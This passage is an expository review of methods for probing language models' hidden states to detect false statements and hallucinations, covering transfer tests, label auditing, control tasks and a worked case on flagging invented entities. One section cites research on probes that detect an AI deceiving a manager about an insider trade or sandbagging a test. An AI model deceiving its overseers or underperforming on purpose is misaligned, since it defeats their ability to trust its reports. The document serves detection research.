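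The model's training can also change the geometry. Probes trained on four of the ordinary types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.59 for 8B and 0.62 for 70B. A probe that transfers in one version of a model may therefore not transfer in another.

### From bare statements to chat

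In the role-play test, von Klinski and colleagues compared two probes trained on the same statements about cities and Spanish words. For the first, which was closer to earlier work, they ran each statement alone through Llama 3.3 70B and read the statement's final token. For the second, they had a user ask for a fact, put the statement in the assistant's reply, and read the token that marks the end of the reply.

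| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on bare statements | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| Trained on the same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |

Most of the bare-statement probe's failure when the model played a flat-earther was due to how the experimenters had set up the probe. Its AUROC was 0.607, while the chat-format probe reached 0.885 on the same answers without training on any new facts or any answers the model wrote. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that the model loses track of the truth while playing the role. The comparison changes both the format and the token, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

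Yoo and Skapars (2026) found a related result for deception in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play scenarios, then tested them on situations such as reporting an insider trade to a manager or deliberately doing badly on a test ("sandbagging"). New probes trained on each situation scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the model's activations did contain the information needed to detect deception.

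To test whether the role-play data could have produced a better probe, they split the model's hidden states on that data into principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. They then trained probes on selected components only, always fitting the weights to the role-play data.

| Components used | Insider trade report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 0.706 | 0.606 |
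| 19 components chosen by a language model from descriptions of them | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 chosen using labels from the new situation | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The last row depends on labels that a user wouldn't normally have, so Yoo and Skapars treat it as an upper limit. The middle row is more practical, but the gain for sandbagging is small. Selecting the components that the original probe weighted most heavily did no better than using the full hidden state. This fits the idea that an ordinary probe relies mainly on features specific to its training data.

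### Whether each task has its own signal

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) made the main case that models represent correctness differently in different tasks. They had four models, all versions of Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, answer questions from ten datasets without restricting the form of the answers. The datasets included factual questions, arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and the sentiment of film reviews.

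Their first finding was about which token to read. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the exact answer is "Hartford", and everything after it could change without affecting whether the answer is right. They used a language model to locate the exact answer in each response and trained linear probes at several positions. These are the AUROCs for the two versions tuned to follow instructions:

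| Signal | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, WinoBias | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, WinoBias | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Lowest output score (logit) in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

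The token position a probe uses matters when comparing synthetic statements with the model's own answers. In Azaria and Mitchell's templates, the last token is at or near the answer, so a probe there is close to the right place. In an answer such as "The Chicago Bears won Super Bowl XX", the team's name comes first and the last token is part of what the question asked about. Some of the apparent difference between synthetic and generated text could therefore be a difference in word order.

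The high scores need qualifying because the top row shows that a probe can predict whether the answer will be right, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.82, from the model's hidden state before the model writes anything. A probe at that position may detect whether the model has the relevant knowledge, or just which questions are hard. WinoBias, for instance, tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns, so a probe might predict many of the errors just by detecting sentences that go against a stereotype.

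Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other nine datasets. Their method favored the probes, since they used the token and layer that worked best on the test dataset and scored each probe as $\max(\text{AUROC}, 1-\text{AUROC})$, which counts a reversed signal as success. Most scores were above 0.5, but few were higher than that of the output-based method in the table's last row. The exceptions were mainly between similar tasks, such as two collections of factual questions or two tests of common-sense reasoning. The researchers concluded that models have many "skill-specific" ways of encoding truthfulness instead of a universal one.

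The data support a weaker conclusion. A transferred probe that does no better than the output scores isn't necessarily using the same information. And since each probe was trained on one dataset, poor transfer would also occur if a general direction existed but narrow training had missed it. Ying and colleagues make this objection, and their results suggest an intermediate picture in which different sets of domains share different directions. When they erased the direction for one type of truth and retrained the probes, each new probe still transferred to some types and failed on others.

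Later work also questions whether the task is the right unit of analysis. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) proposes that even within factual question answering, hidden states can carry two kinds of truthfulness signal. One depends on information flowing from the question, which the researchers test by blocking that flow, as Cheang and colleagues blocked information from a subject's name. The other depends on the answer alone. The researchers studied 12 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four question datasets. If the two signals are separate, a probe could fail to transfer between datasets for the same task because the answers in each dataset rely on the signals in different proportions.

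### Typos, word order and translation

Transfer tests like these always leave some doubt about whether a better probe would have worked. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller and colleagues reduce that doubt by training and testing each probe on the same kind of altered text. If the model's representations of true and false statements remain separable after the text is altered, retraining should find the boundary between them.

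They used ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, including the True-False dataset. They added increasing amounts of typos or stray punctuation, negated the statements, reordered the clauses to match the speech of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, or machine-translated the statements into French and Spanish. They trained a SAPLMA-style probe and a linear probe on each version. They also asked the model whether each statement was true and recorded the probability of "true", a method known as P(True).

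On the unaltered True-False statements, all three methods had AUROCs of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then fitted a straight line to AUROC against average perplexity for all the versions. The slope was $-0.43$ for the linear probe, $-0.46$ for the SAPLMA-style probe and $-0.64$ for P(True), so performance fell as the text became more unusual for the model. It fell fastest for P(True), which asks the model directly, and this suggests that the hidden states kept some information that the answers had lost.

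It is hard to say how steep these slopes are in practical terms. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but with one predictor a fully standardised slope equals the correlation and can't go below $-1$. They report $-1.76$ for the MMLU dataset and $-1.53$ for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so they must have scaled the numbers in some other way. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the MMLU slope as $-0.53$. The slopes are consistently negative across models and datasets, but the finding that the largest model was the least robust needs more support.

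The alterations had different effects. Negation did not harm the SAPLMA-style probe once its training data contained negated statements. Haller and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures on negation came from the trained probes, not the representations. Typos, punctuation and unusual word order lowered AUROC roughly in line with the rise in perplexity. Translation lowered it considerably without a measurable rise in perplexity, so unfamiliar wording, as measured by perplexity, can't fully explain the drops in AUROC.

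The typo result could have explanations other than a collapse of knowledge. A misspelt name may no longer identify the person or city, so the model can't retrieve the fact even if it learned it well. Stray punctuation may also change which token comes last. The researchers partly addressed the question of knowledge by keeping only MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. The starting AUROC was higher for these questions, but it declined about as steeply.

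This fragility doesn't by itself explain why probes fail on a model's own answers. In the plots of AUROC against perplexity, probes did best on low-perplexity text, and sampled text usually has low perplexity in its original context. If perplexity were the main problem, probes should do better on the model's own fluent sentences than on "Much to learn, you still have".

Removing the questions from a dataset could raise the perplexity of the answers, because an answer that was likely after its question may be surprising without it. Unusual prompts, rare names and high sampling temperatures could also raise perplexity. An experimenter can check by measuring the perplexity of the text exactly as the probe receives it.

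### What a probe's score says about knowledge

The claim that a model "knows" its statement is false can mean several things. The weakest meaning is that a probe can decode whether the statement is true from the model's hidden states, and a probe's score directly measures only this. A stronger meaning is that the model also has the right answer. The strongest is that this information was present while the model wrote and could have changed what it wrote.

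Gekhman and colleagues point out that even a probe that classifies single answers correctly may only be detecting uncertainty, and that recognising a wrong answer doesn't require knowing the right one. They therefore rank all the candidate answers to a question. They call knowledge "hidden" when a score based on the model's internal states ranks the candidates better than any score based on its output probabilities.

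In one example, Gemma-2-9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same number.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | P(True) when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
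| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would usually write "BMW", while the probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones. But every probe score is below 0.5, so the probe would reject all six answers, including the correct ones, if it were used as an ordinary classifier. Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge by how the probe ranks the answers, and measuring only accuracy at the usual threshold would have missed that knowledge.

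The probe could have learned to detect likelihood instead of truth. It was trained mostly on questions that the model answered correctly by greedy decoding. That answer was the correct example, and a wrong answer sampled at high temperature was the wrong example, so the correct examples probably had higher likelihoods. But a probe that had learned only likelihood couldn't have ranked "Volvo Buses" first or outperformed the answer's probability across all three models.

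Together with the correct answers that the probe ranked first but the models never wrote, this is strong evidence that the models encode more than they express. But it shows something closer to recognition than to recall, because the probe reads the hidden state after the model has processed both the question and a candidate answer. When the model writes "BMW", it has not processed "Volvo Buses" as an answer, so the hidden state that the probe would score highly doesn't exist yet. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the model was aware of the better answer and withheld it.

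The practical gain was also modest. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average, and letting the probe choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer wherever sampling had missed it, accuracy rose to 32.0%. The probe could therefore recognise many correct answers that the model had not generated.

Testing whether a model also uses the information requires an intervention. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the hidden states of Llama 8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured how this changed the difference between the log-probability of the correct answer and that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one domain increased the difference by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong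 answer's by $e^{0.05}\approx1.05$. The domain-general direction reduced the difference by 0.07.

The effects were small, and smallest where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. The specific directions mostly reinforced right answers that the model already favoured. The general direction may still be useful for monitoring, but this experiment gives no evidence that the model relies on it to answer correctly. The experiment doesn't rule out such reliance, because the researchers intervened at only one layer and the direction also contained variation related to sycophancy.

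A low score is at least as hard to interpret as a high one, because a probe can miss information that is present. The bare-statement probe missed information that the chat-format probe found in the same answers, and probes at the last token missed some information that was readable at the tokens of the exact answer. Most of these studies also used only linear probes for their transfer tests, so they could have missed information encoded nonlinearly.

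The same caution applies to the near-chance results on quiz questions that the model answers correctly about half the time. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and used a probe at the exact answer to choose one. With Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, this was substantially more accurate than greedy decoding on questions where right and wrong answers were about equally common, and on those where the model was usually wrong but sometimes right. These questions are similar to the ones Servedio and colleagues selected. The two studies used different models, tokens and probably contexts, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered, but it makes it unlikely that models in general lack any usable signal on such questions.

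## How to design a probing experiment whose result carries over

Experimenters could have caught many of the failures described so far by making a few decisions before training a probe. Each decision limits the ones after it, so the order matters.

### State the claim and the texts it covers

Testing whether the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B separate true statements about cities from false ones requires different data from testing whether a probe will catch wrong dates in the answers the model gives to history students. An experimenter who writes down the model, the kind of prompt and the kind of error that a claim covers is less likely to test a narrow claim and then report a broad one. Hammond asked psychologists to be similarly specific when he objected to vague appeals to the real world.

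The claim also determines which cues a probe may use. A tool that only has to predict errors can use the model's familiarity with the subject, but an experiment on whether the model knows that a particular sentence is false has to rule that cue out.

### Sample from the model and keep the prompt

The probed model should generate the test text by answering the prompts that the claim about the probe covers, with the same temperature, system prompt and length limit as in actual use. The test then contains the model's own errors at about the rate they occur in use. Training data can come from more sources, since text from another model sometimes works nearly as well.

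The experimenter should save the full prompt and the generated tokens, then run them through the model together to get the hidden states. If the answer is run without its question, the hidden states may lack a signal that was present when the model wrote the answer.

Filters such as the half-right rule change which cues predict the label. Reporting the probe's score on both the filtered and unfiltered samples shows how much the filter affected it.

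### Label against evidence, then audit the labels

The labels should be based on evidence outside the model, such as a source document or a web search, and people should check a random sample of them. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a probe that is 80% accurate appears only 74% accurate, by the earlier formula for random label errors.

A small audit of the labels leaves a lot of uncertainty. If people check 100 labels and find 10 errors, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 6% to 17%. A probe with a measured accuracy of 74% could then have a true accuracy anywhere from 77% to 87%.

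Label errors that are not random can make a detector look more accurate than it is if the detector makes the same errors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) scored several detectors against human labels and against labels from a language-model judge, which was right 74.9% of the time. One detector, which used the judge's prompt plus three worked examples, was 73.8% accurate against the human labels and 93.0% against the judge's. These three figures imply that the detector and the judge were both wrong on about 22% of the responses. Randomly flipping 15% of the human labels instead lowered the detector's measured accuracy to 65.6%, close to the 66.7% calculated for random errors.

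A probe can learn the judge's systematic errors even though the two share no prompt. If the judge tends to accept answers that contain familiar names, a probe trained on its labels will learn to do the same, and a test labeled by the same judge will count the resulting mistakes as correct. An audit should therefore record the kinds of mistakes the judge makes as well as how many.

Human annotators also make mistakes, especially with long sources. Chen and colleagues found that their trained annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two agreed, so they collected up to six labels for each sentence.

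### Fix the token, the layer and the split

Experimenters should choose the token and layer before they see the test scores. Suppose they try five layers and four ways of choosing or averaging tokens, and test all 20 probes on the same 245 answers, half of them true. Even if every probe guessed at random, independently of the others, the best would score about 56% on average. Real probes share some of their errors, so the best score is usually inflated by less than this, but reporting only that score is still misleading.

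The layer needs to be chosen on a separate validation set drawn from the target text, because Azaria and Mitchell's best layer on synthetic statements was not the best one on generated sentences. The rule for choosing which token's hidden state to read also has to work on new text. Orgad and colleagues read the hidden state at the exact answer, which requires a reliable way to find that answer in each response.

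All answers to one question should be kept together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a probe can train on "Guinevere's husband was Arthur", labelled true, and then be tested on "Arthur was the husband of Guinevere", which it would get right because it had memorized the label. Different versions of one source text should also be kept together. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, made altered versions of English translations from Sinhala and kept every version of a sentence in the same part of the data. To claim that a probe works on new subjects or tasks, the experimenter has to hold out whole subjects or tasks from training.

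### Compare the probe with simpler explanations

A text-only baseline is a classifier that uses only the words and is trained on the same labels and split as the probe. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the hidden states add anything.

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke show why the baseline needs its own training. Their detector is a fine-tuned language model that reads a Sinhala sentence with its English translation and marks wrong words. Its AUROC for whole sentences was 0.970, but fell to 0.507 when they removed the Sinhala at test time. A new detector trained without the Sinhala from the start reached 0.850, so the English alone did contain clues to the labels. Removing an input at test time shows whether a trained detector depends on it, but measuring how well the remaining text predicts the labels requires retraining.

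The right baseline depends on the question. A simple classifier based on word counts and length can expose crude cues in the wording. A large language model fine-tuned on the text may rely on factual knowledge, so its success doesn't prove that the wording gave away the labels. It is still the right baseline for a probe meant as a practical tool.

The probability of the answer is another cheap comparison, since the model computes it anyway.

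A third comparison trains a probe on another model's hidden states for the same text, as CH-Wang and colleagues did with the different sizes of Llama 2. If a probe works clearly better on the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, that would be evidence that those states contain information specific to that model, but only if the second model encodes as much factual knowledge.

### Control tasks

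A flexible probe can also score well by memorising its training data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this using ELMo, an older language model. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from 45 possibilities. The control task assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying each word and memorising its label.

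They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 intermediate units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 intermediate units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large network could have reached most of its score by memorising words. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs or units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

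Factuality probes need a different control. If the experimenter gives each question a random label and keeps all of that question's answers in either the training set or the test set, no probe can predict the labels of new questions, so the control always scores at chance. A useful control has to involve something that appears in both sets.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. States from earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROCs were higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263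 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

For factuality, an experimenter could shuffle the labels among answers to the same question, in both the training and the test data. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn which questions the model tends to get right, but not which individual answers are right. In the earlier example with one well-known and one little-known person, a detector of familiarity has an AUROC of 0.86 both before and after shuffling. If a probe scored 0.90 on the real labels and its control scored 0.86, telling right from wrong answers to the same question would have added only about 0.04.

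*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because giving each word one random label creates a task unlike language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, and because the best model for such a task only memorises the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where control tasks were misleading. Its probe was 74.48% accurate on random labels, only 19.80 points lower than on parts of speech. That would make it the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be described with the help of the hidden states, which also accounts for the effort the probe needs.

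Neither approach detects shortcut cues, because a probe can learn to use one without memorising anything.

### Train and test on both kinds of data

An experiment with two training sets and two test sets can show whether a failure comes from the training data:

| Training data | Test on synthetic errors | Test on the model's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic errors | Can the probe learn the synthetic errors? | Does what it learned carry over? |
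| The model's own errors | Are the synthetic errors easy for a probe that learned the real ones? | Can this kind of probe work on the real ones at all? |

If a probe trained on synthetic statements scores high on synthetic statements but low on text the model wrote, the scores show a drop but not its cause. If a second probe, trained on model-written text, scores high on that kind of text, the hidden states contain a usable signal that the first probe did not learn from the synthetic data. CH-Wang and colleagues found this pattern in restaurant descriptions. If the second probe also scores low, the experimenter should suspect the labels, the choice of tokens, a missing prompt or the model's lack of knowledge before blaming synthetic training.

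The four cells should differ only in where the errors come from. The training sets should be the same size and have the same share of errors, and the same model should have written all the text. An experimenter can arrange this by changing one fact in each of the model's correct answers.

The test set also needs cases in which truth differs from the other properties a probe is most likely to track, such as plausibility. If plausibility matches truth in 90% of answers, a probe that tracks plausibility will be 90% accurate overall but wrong whenever the two differ. Only about 100 of 1,000 random answers would reveal this, so it makes sense to collect more such cases and report the probe's accuracy on them separately. Suitable cases include correct answers that the model finds unlikely, wrong answers it rates as more likely than the right ones, negations, and true statements that follow an instruction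 to say something false.

### Report the ranking, the threshold and the uncertainty

A report should give both the AUROC and the accuracy at a threshold set beforehand on separate data with about the same error rate as the target text. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke note that thresholds tuned on their synthetic data, where half the translations contain errors, flag too many real translations.

For an accuracy of 64% on 245 independent items, the 95% margin is

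$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.64\times0.36}{245}}\approx0.06$$

or about ±6 percentage points. Azaria and Mitchell's 245 generated sentences give this much precision. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

Several answers to one question provide less information than the same number of answers to different questions. With $m$ answers per question and a correlation of $\rho$ between the probe's successes on them, the effective sample size is

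$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With $m=10$ answers per question and a correlation of $\rho=0.3$ between answers to the same question, 2,450 answers carry about as much information as 660 independent ones. Resampling whole questions instead of single answers gives a confidence interval that accounts for this correlation. When two probes judge the same answers, the relevant interval is for the difference between their scores.

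### The 2026 benchmark proposals

Proposals for building hallucination benchmarks now include some of these steps. Chen and colleagues list seven desirable properties and call two essential: the model should have produced the errors naturally, and people should have checked the test labels. The others include long source texts, several models and several subject areas. None of the 23 existing benchmarks they examined has all seven, so they built one called TRIVIA+, in which three models answer questions from a source.

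Their evidence that natural errors matter comes from detectors that read text, not from probes. They compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to act as a judge, with a version of Mistral 7B that they fine-tuned on each collection's own labels:

| Collection | Errors | F1 for flagging everything | Prompted judge, F1 | Fine-tuned detector, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote them on instruction | 0.67 | 0.825 | 0.996 |
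| RAGTruth, questions | Natural | about 0.30 | 0.617 | 0.671 |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.52 | 0.694 | 0.663 |

The floor for RAGTruth assumes that 18% of the test answers contain a hallucination, a rate derived from the precision, recall and accuracy Chen and colleagues report.

Raw scores are much lower on natural errors than on deliberate ones, partly because the floor differs between datasets. The prompted judge beat the floor by about 0.16 on HaluEval, 0.31 on RAGTruth and 0.18 on TRIVIA+, so natural errors were not clearly harder for it. The fine-tuned detector gives better evidence of a difference, because it became nearly perfect only on HaluEval. This suggests that ChatGPT's deliberate errors share some pattern that a detector can learn from labels.

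The collections also differ in source length, which averages 344 characters in HaluEval and about 9,300 in TRIVIA+. The fine-tuned detector's F1 on TRIVIA+ fell from 0.725 for sources under 1,000 characters to 0.504 for those over 5,000. Length explains some of the gap, but even the score on short sources is far below 0.996.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, classify benchmarks by whether their errors are natural, synthetic or semi-natural. Semi-natural errors are the model's own, but researchers chose or changed the conditions to provoke them, for example by withholding the document needed to answer.

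Much data called "natural" is better classed as semi-natural. To build TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues kept questions for which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, because they expected more errors there. They didn't alter any answers, but this selection makes the dataset closer to semi-natural by Belikova and Rykov's definition. It also means that the dataset's 35% error rate is not an estimate of how often the models err in ordinary use.

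Belikova and Rykov warn that success on synthetic errors may not transfer to natural ones. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it concerns how to score marked passages when annotators disagree about where an error begins and ends. It doesn't include a comparison that changes only the origin of the errors.

### When synthetic data are enough

Synthetic data is useful in practice because natural errors can be scarce and expensive to label. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, had 468 pairs of sources and generated texts from a travel company's products, but too few hallucinations to test a detector, so they had GPT-4o change a fact in a sentence or add a new one. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke had no labelled errors for translation from Sinhala to English, so they generated 45,000 sentence pairs.

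Synthetic data also let an experimenter change one thing at a time. Jing and colleagues took 51 summaries of five sentences each and replaced one sentence after another with an unfaithful version, to see how a detector's score changed as the share of unfaithful sentences rose from 0% to 100%. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke compared types of error and found that their detector had an F1 of 0.934 when words were replaced by their opposites but 0.804 when the subject and object of a sentence were swapped. Natural errors rarely vary so neatly, and they differ from correct text in many ways at once.

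Researchers can also insert known errors into the text and count how many a labelling procedure finds, which lets them estimate how many errors it misses. Having people check a sample of the errors the procedure found only shows how many of those are real.

Synthetic data are enough to show that hidden states carry information about truth in a defined set of statements, to test whether a probe follows a particular cue other than truth, and to debug an experiment before paying for labels. They may also be good training data as long as the test data are natural, which is what de Vries and colleagues advised for language technology. They can't show how many real errors a probe will catch, which threshold to use, or which of two detectors will do better in practice.

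Synthetic labels can also be wrong. A model told to write a falsehood may write something true. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's procedure labelled some harmless synonym substitutions, such as "stated" for "said", as errors.

### A worked case: invented names and dates in long answers

Oscar Obeso, Andy Arditi and colleagues follow many of these steps in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Their goal is specifically to flag made-up names, dates, citations and similar details while a model is writing a long answer.

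The answers came from five models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, sampled at a low temperature of 0.1. The prompts covered topics such as medicine, law, famous people and research literature, and included an instruction to give as many specific details as possible. The models wrote the errors themselves, but this instruction probably led them to make more, so the data are semi-natural in Belikova and Rykov's terms.

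Obeso and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to pick out each detail and search the web for evidence. They labeled a detail as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or if Claude couldn't find enough. An obscure but true detail can therefore be labeled as hallucinated.

To audit the labels, they had a person check 50 details, and that person agreed with 84% of the labels (95% interval about 71% to 92%). They also inserted 904 errors into 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages. The procedure found 80.6% of these errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. It correctly labelled every inserted error it picked out, so the misses came from details it never examined.

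False alarms like these limit what a probe can score. Suppose that 20% of the details are really wrong and that the 15.8% rate also holds for the models' answers. About 39% of the details labelled as hallucinated would then be correct. If these mistakes were random, even a perfect probe would measure an AUROC of only

$$0.61\times1+0.39\times0.5\approx0.81$$

The linear probes scored about 0.85 to 0.87 on the main long-answer test. Either more than 20% of the details were wrong, the labeller made fewer false alarms on these answers, or the probes had partly learned to predict the labeller's mistakes. The probes could have learned to do this by detecting obscurity, since an obscure detail is hard to confirm online and is probably also represented as unfamiliar inside the model.

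Obeso and colleagues placed every probe at about 95% of the model's depth. They scored each detail by its highest-scoring token, because an error can be confined to part of a phrase, such as the final digits of "born in 2002". They also trained LoRA probes, which add small trainable adjustments to the language model's own weights. These probes performed better, but they are weaker evidence about the original model because training changes the hidden states they read.

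The table gives AUROCs. The output-based column shows the best of three measures of the model's uncertainty: the probability of the chosen token, the spread of probabilities over possible next tokens, and how much the meaning varies between sampled continuations.

| Model and test | Best output-based measure | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, long answers | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
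| 8B, long medical answers | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| 8B, TriviaQA | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| 8B, mathematics | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| 70B, long answers | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| 70B, long medical answers | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| 70B, TriviaQA | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| 70B, mathematics | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The results for medical answers are the most encouraging. Obeso and colleagues took these prompts from a collection they never used for training, yet the linear probes did as well on them as on the main test and far better than the output-based measures. The mathematics test also measures transfer, but there the linear probe for the 8B model did no better than the best output-based measure.

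The TriviaQA scores need more caution because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five samples or wrongly in all five. A probe could score perfectly on these questions by detecting only whether the model consistently answers a question correctly, so the score of 0.983 doesn't show that the probe can tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Servedio and colleagues' half-right filter instead keeps questions that the model answers correctly about half the time.

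In the same test, questions may have leaked between the training and test sets. The researchers divided each model's TriviaQA questions into training and test sets, but they trained on answers from several models and did not keep the sets separate across models. A probe may therefore have trained on another model's answer to a question it was tested on. The main long-answer test avoids this because all five models share the same 2,000 test prompts, none of which appears in training.

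Other transfer tests support using long answers for training. For the 8B model, linear probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of short-answer probes when tested on short answers. Probes trained on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind long-answer probes on long answers, however much short data they had. Each model's LoRA probe also transferred to the other models' answers, where its AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 away from its AUROC on its own model's answers. Larger models' probes did better on every model's text. As with the different sizes of Llama 2, this transfer between models is useful for monitoring but gives no evidence of knowledge that only the writing model has.

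Measuring practical performance as well as AUROC shows a probe's limits more clearly. On long answers, the best probes find about 70% of the labelled errors while flagging 10% of the supported details. At those rates, if 5% of details were wrong, only about 27% of the flags would be right. On short factual questions, Obeso and colleagues stopped the 70B model whenever a token's probe score exceeded 0.5. Wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 per 100 questions, but correct answers also fell, from 21 to 10.

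The study has no simple text-only baseline, no control task, no probe trained on synthetic errors, and no intervals for the main scores. The closest substitute for a text-only baseline is a model fine-tuned on the same kind of labels to answer whether a sentence in its own response contains a hallucination. On long answers, it did only slightly better than the untuned model, whose AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.68. This training should have helped more if the wording revealed the labels, but the result surprised the researchers, and other training methods might have worked better.

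The most useful addition would be to test probes on details that are true but obscure or false but familiar, since a probe that detects obscurity rather than error would misclassify them. Obeso and colleagues released their labelled answers, so another group could select such details, check them by hand and train a text-only classifier without generating any new text.
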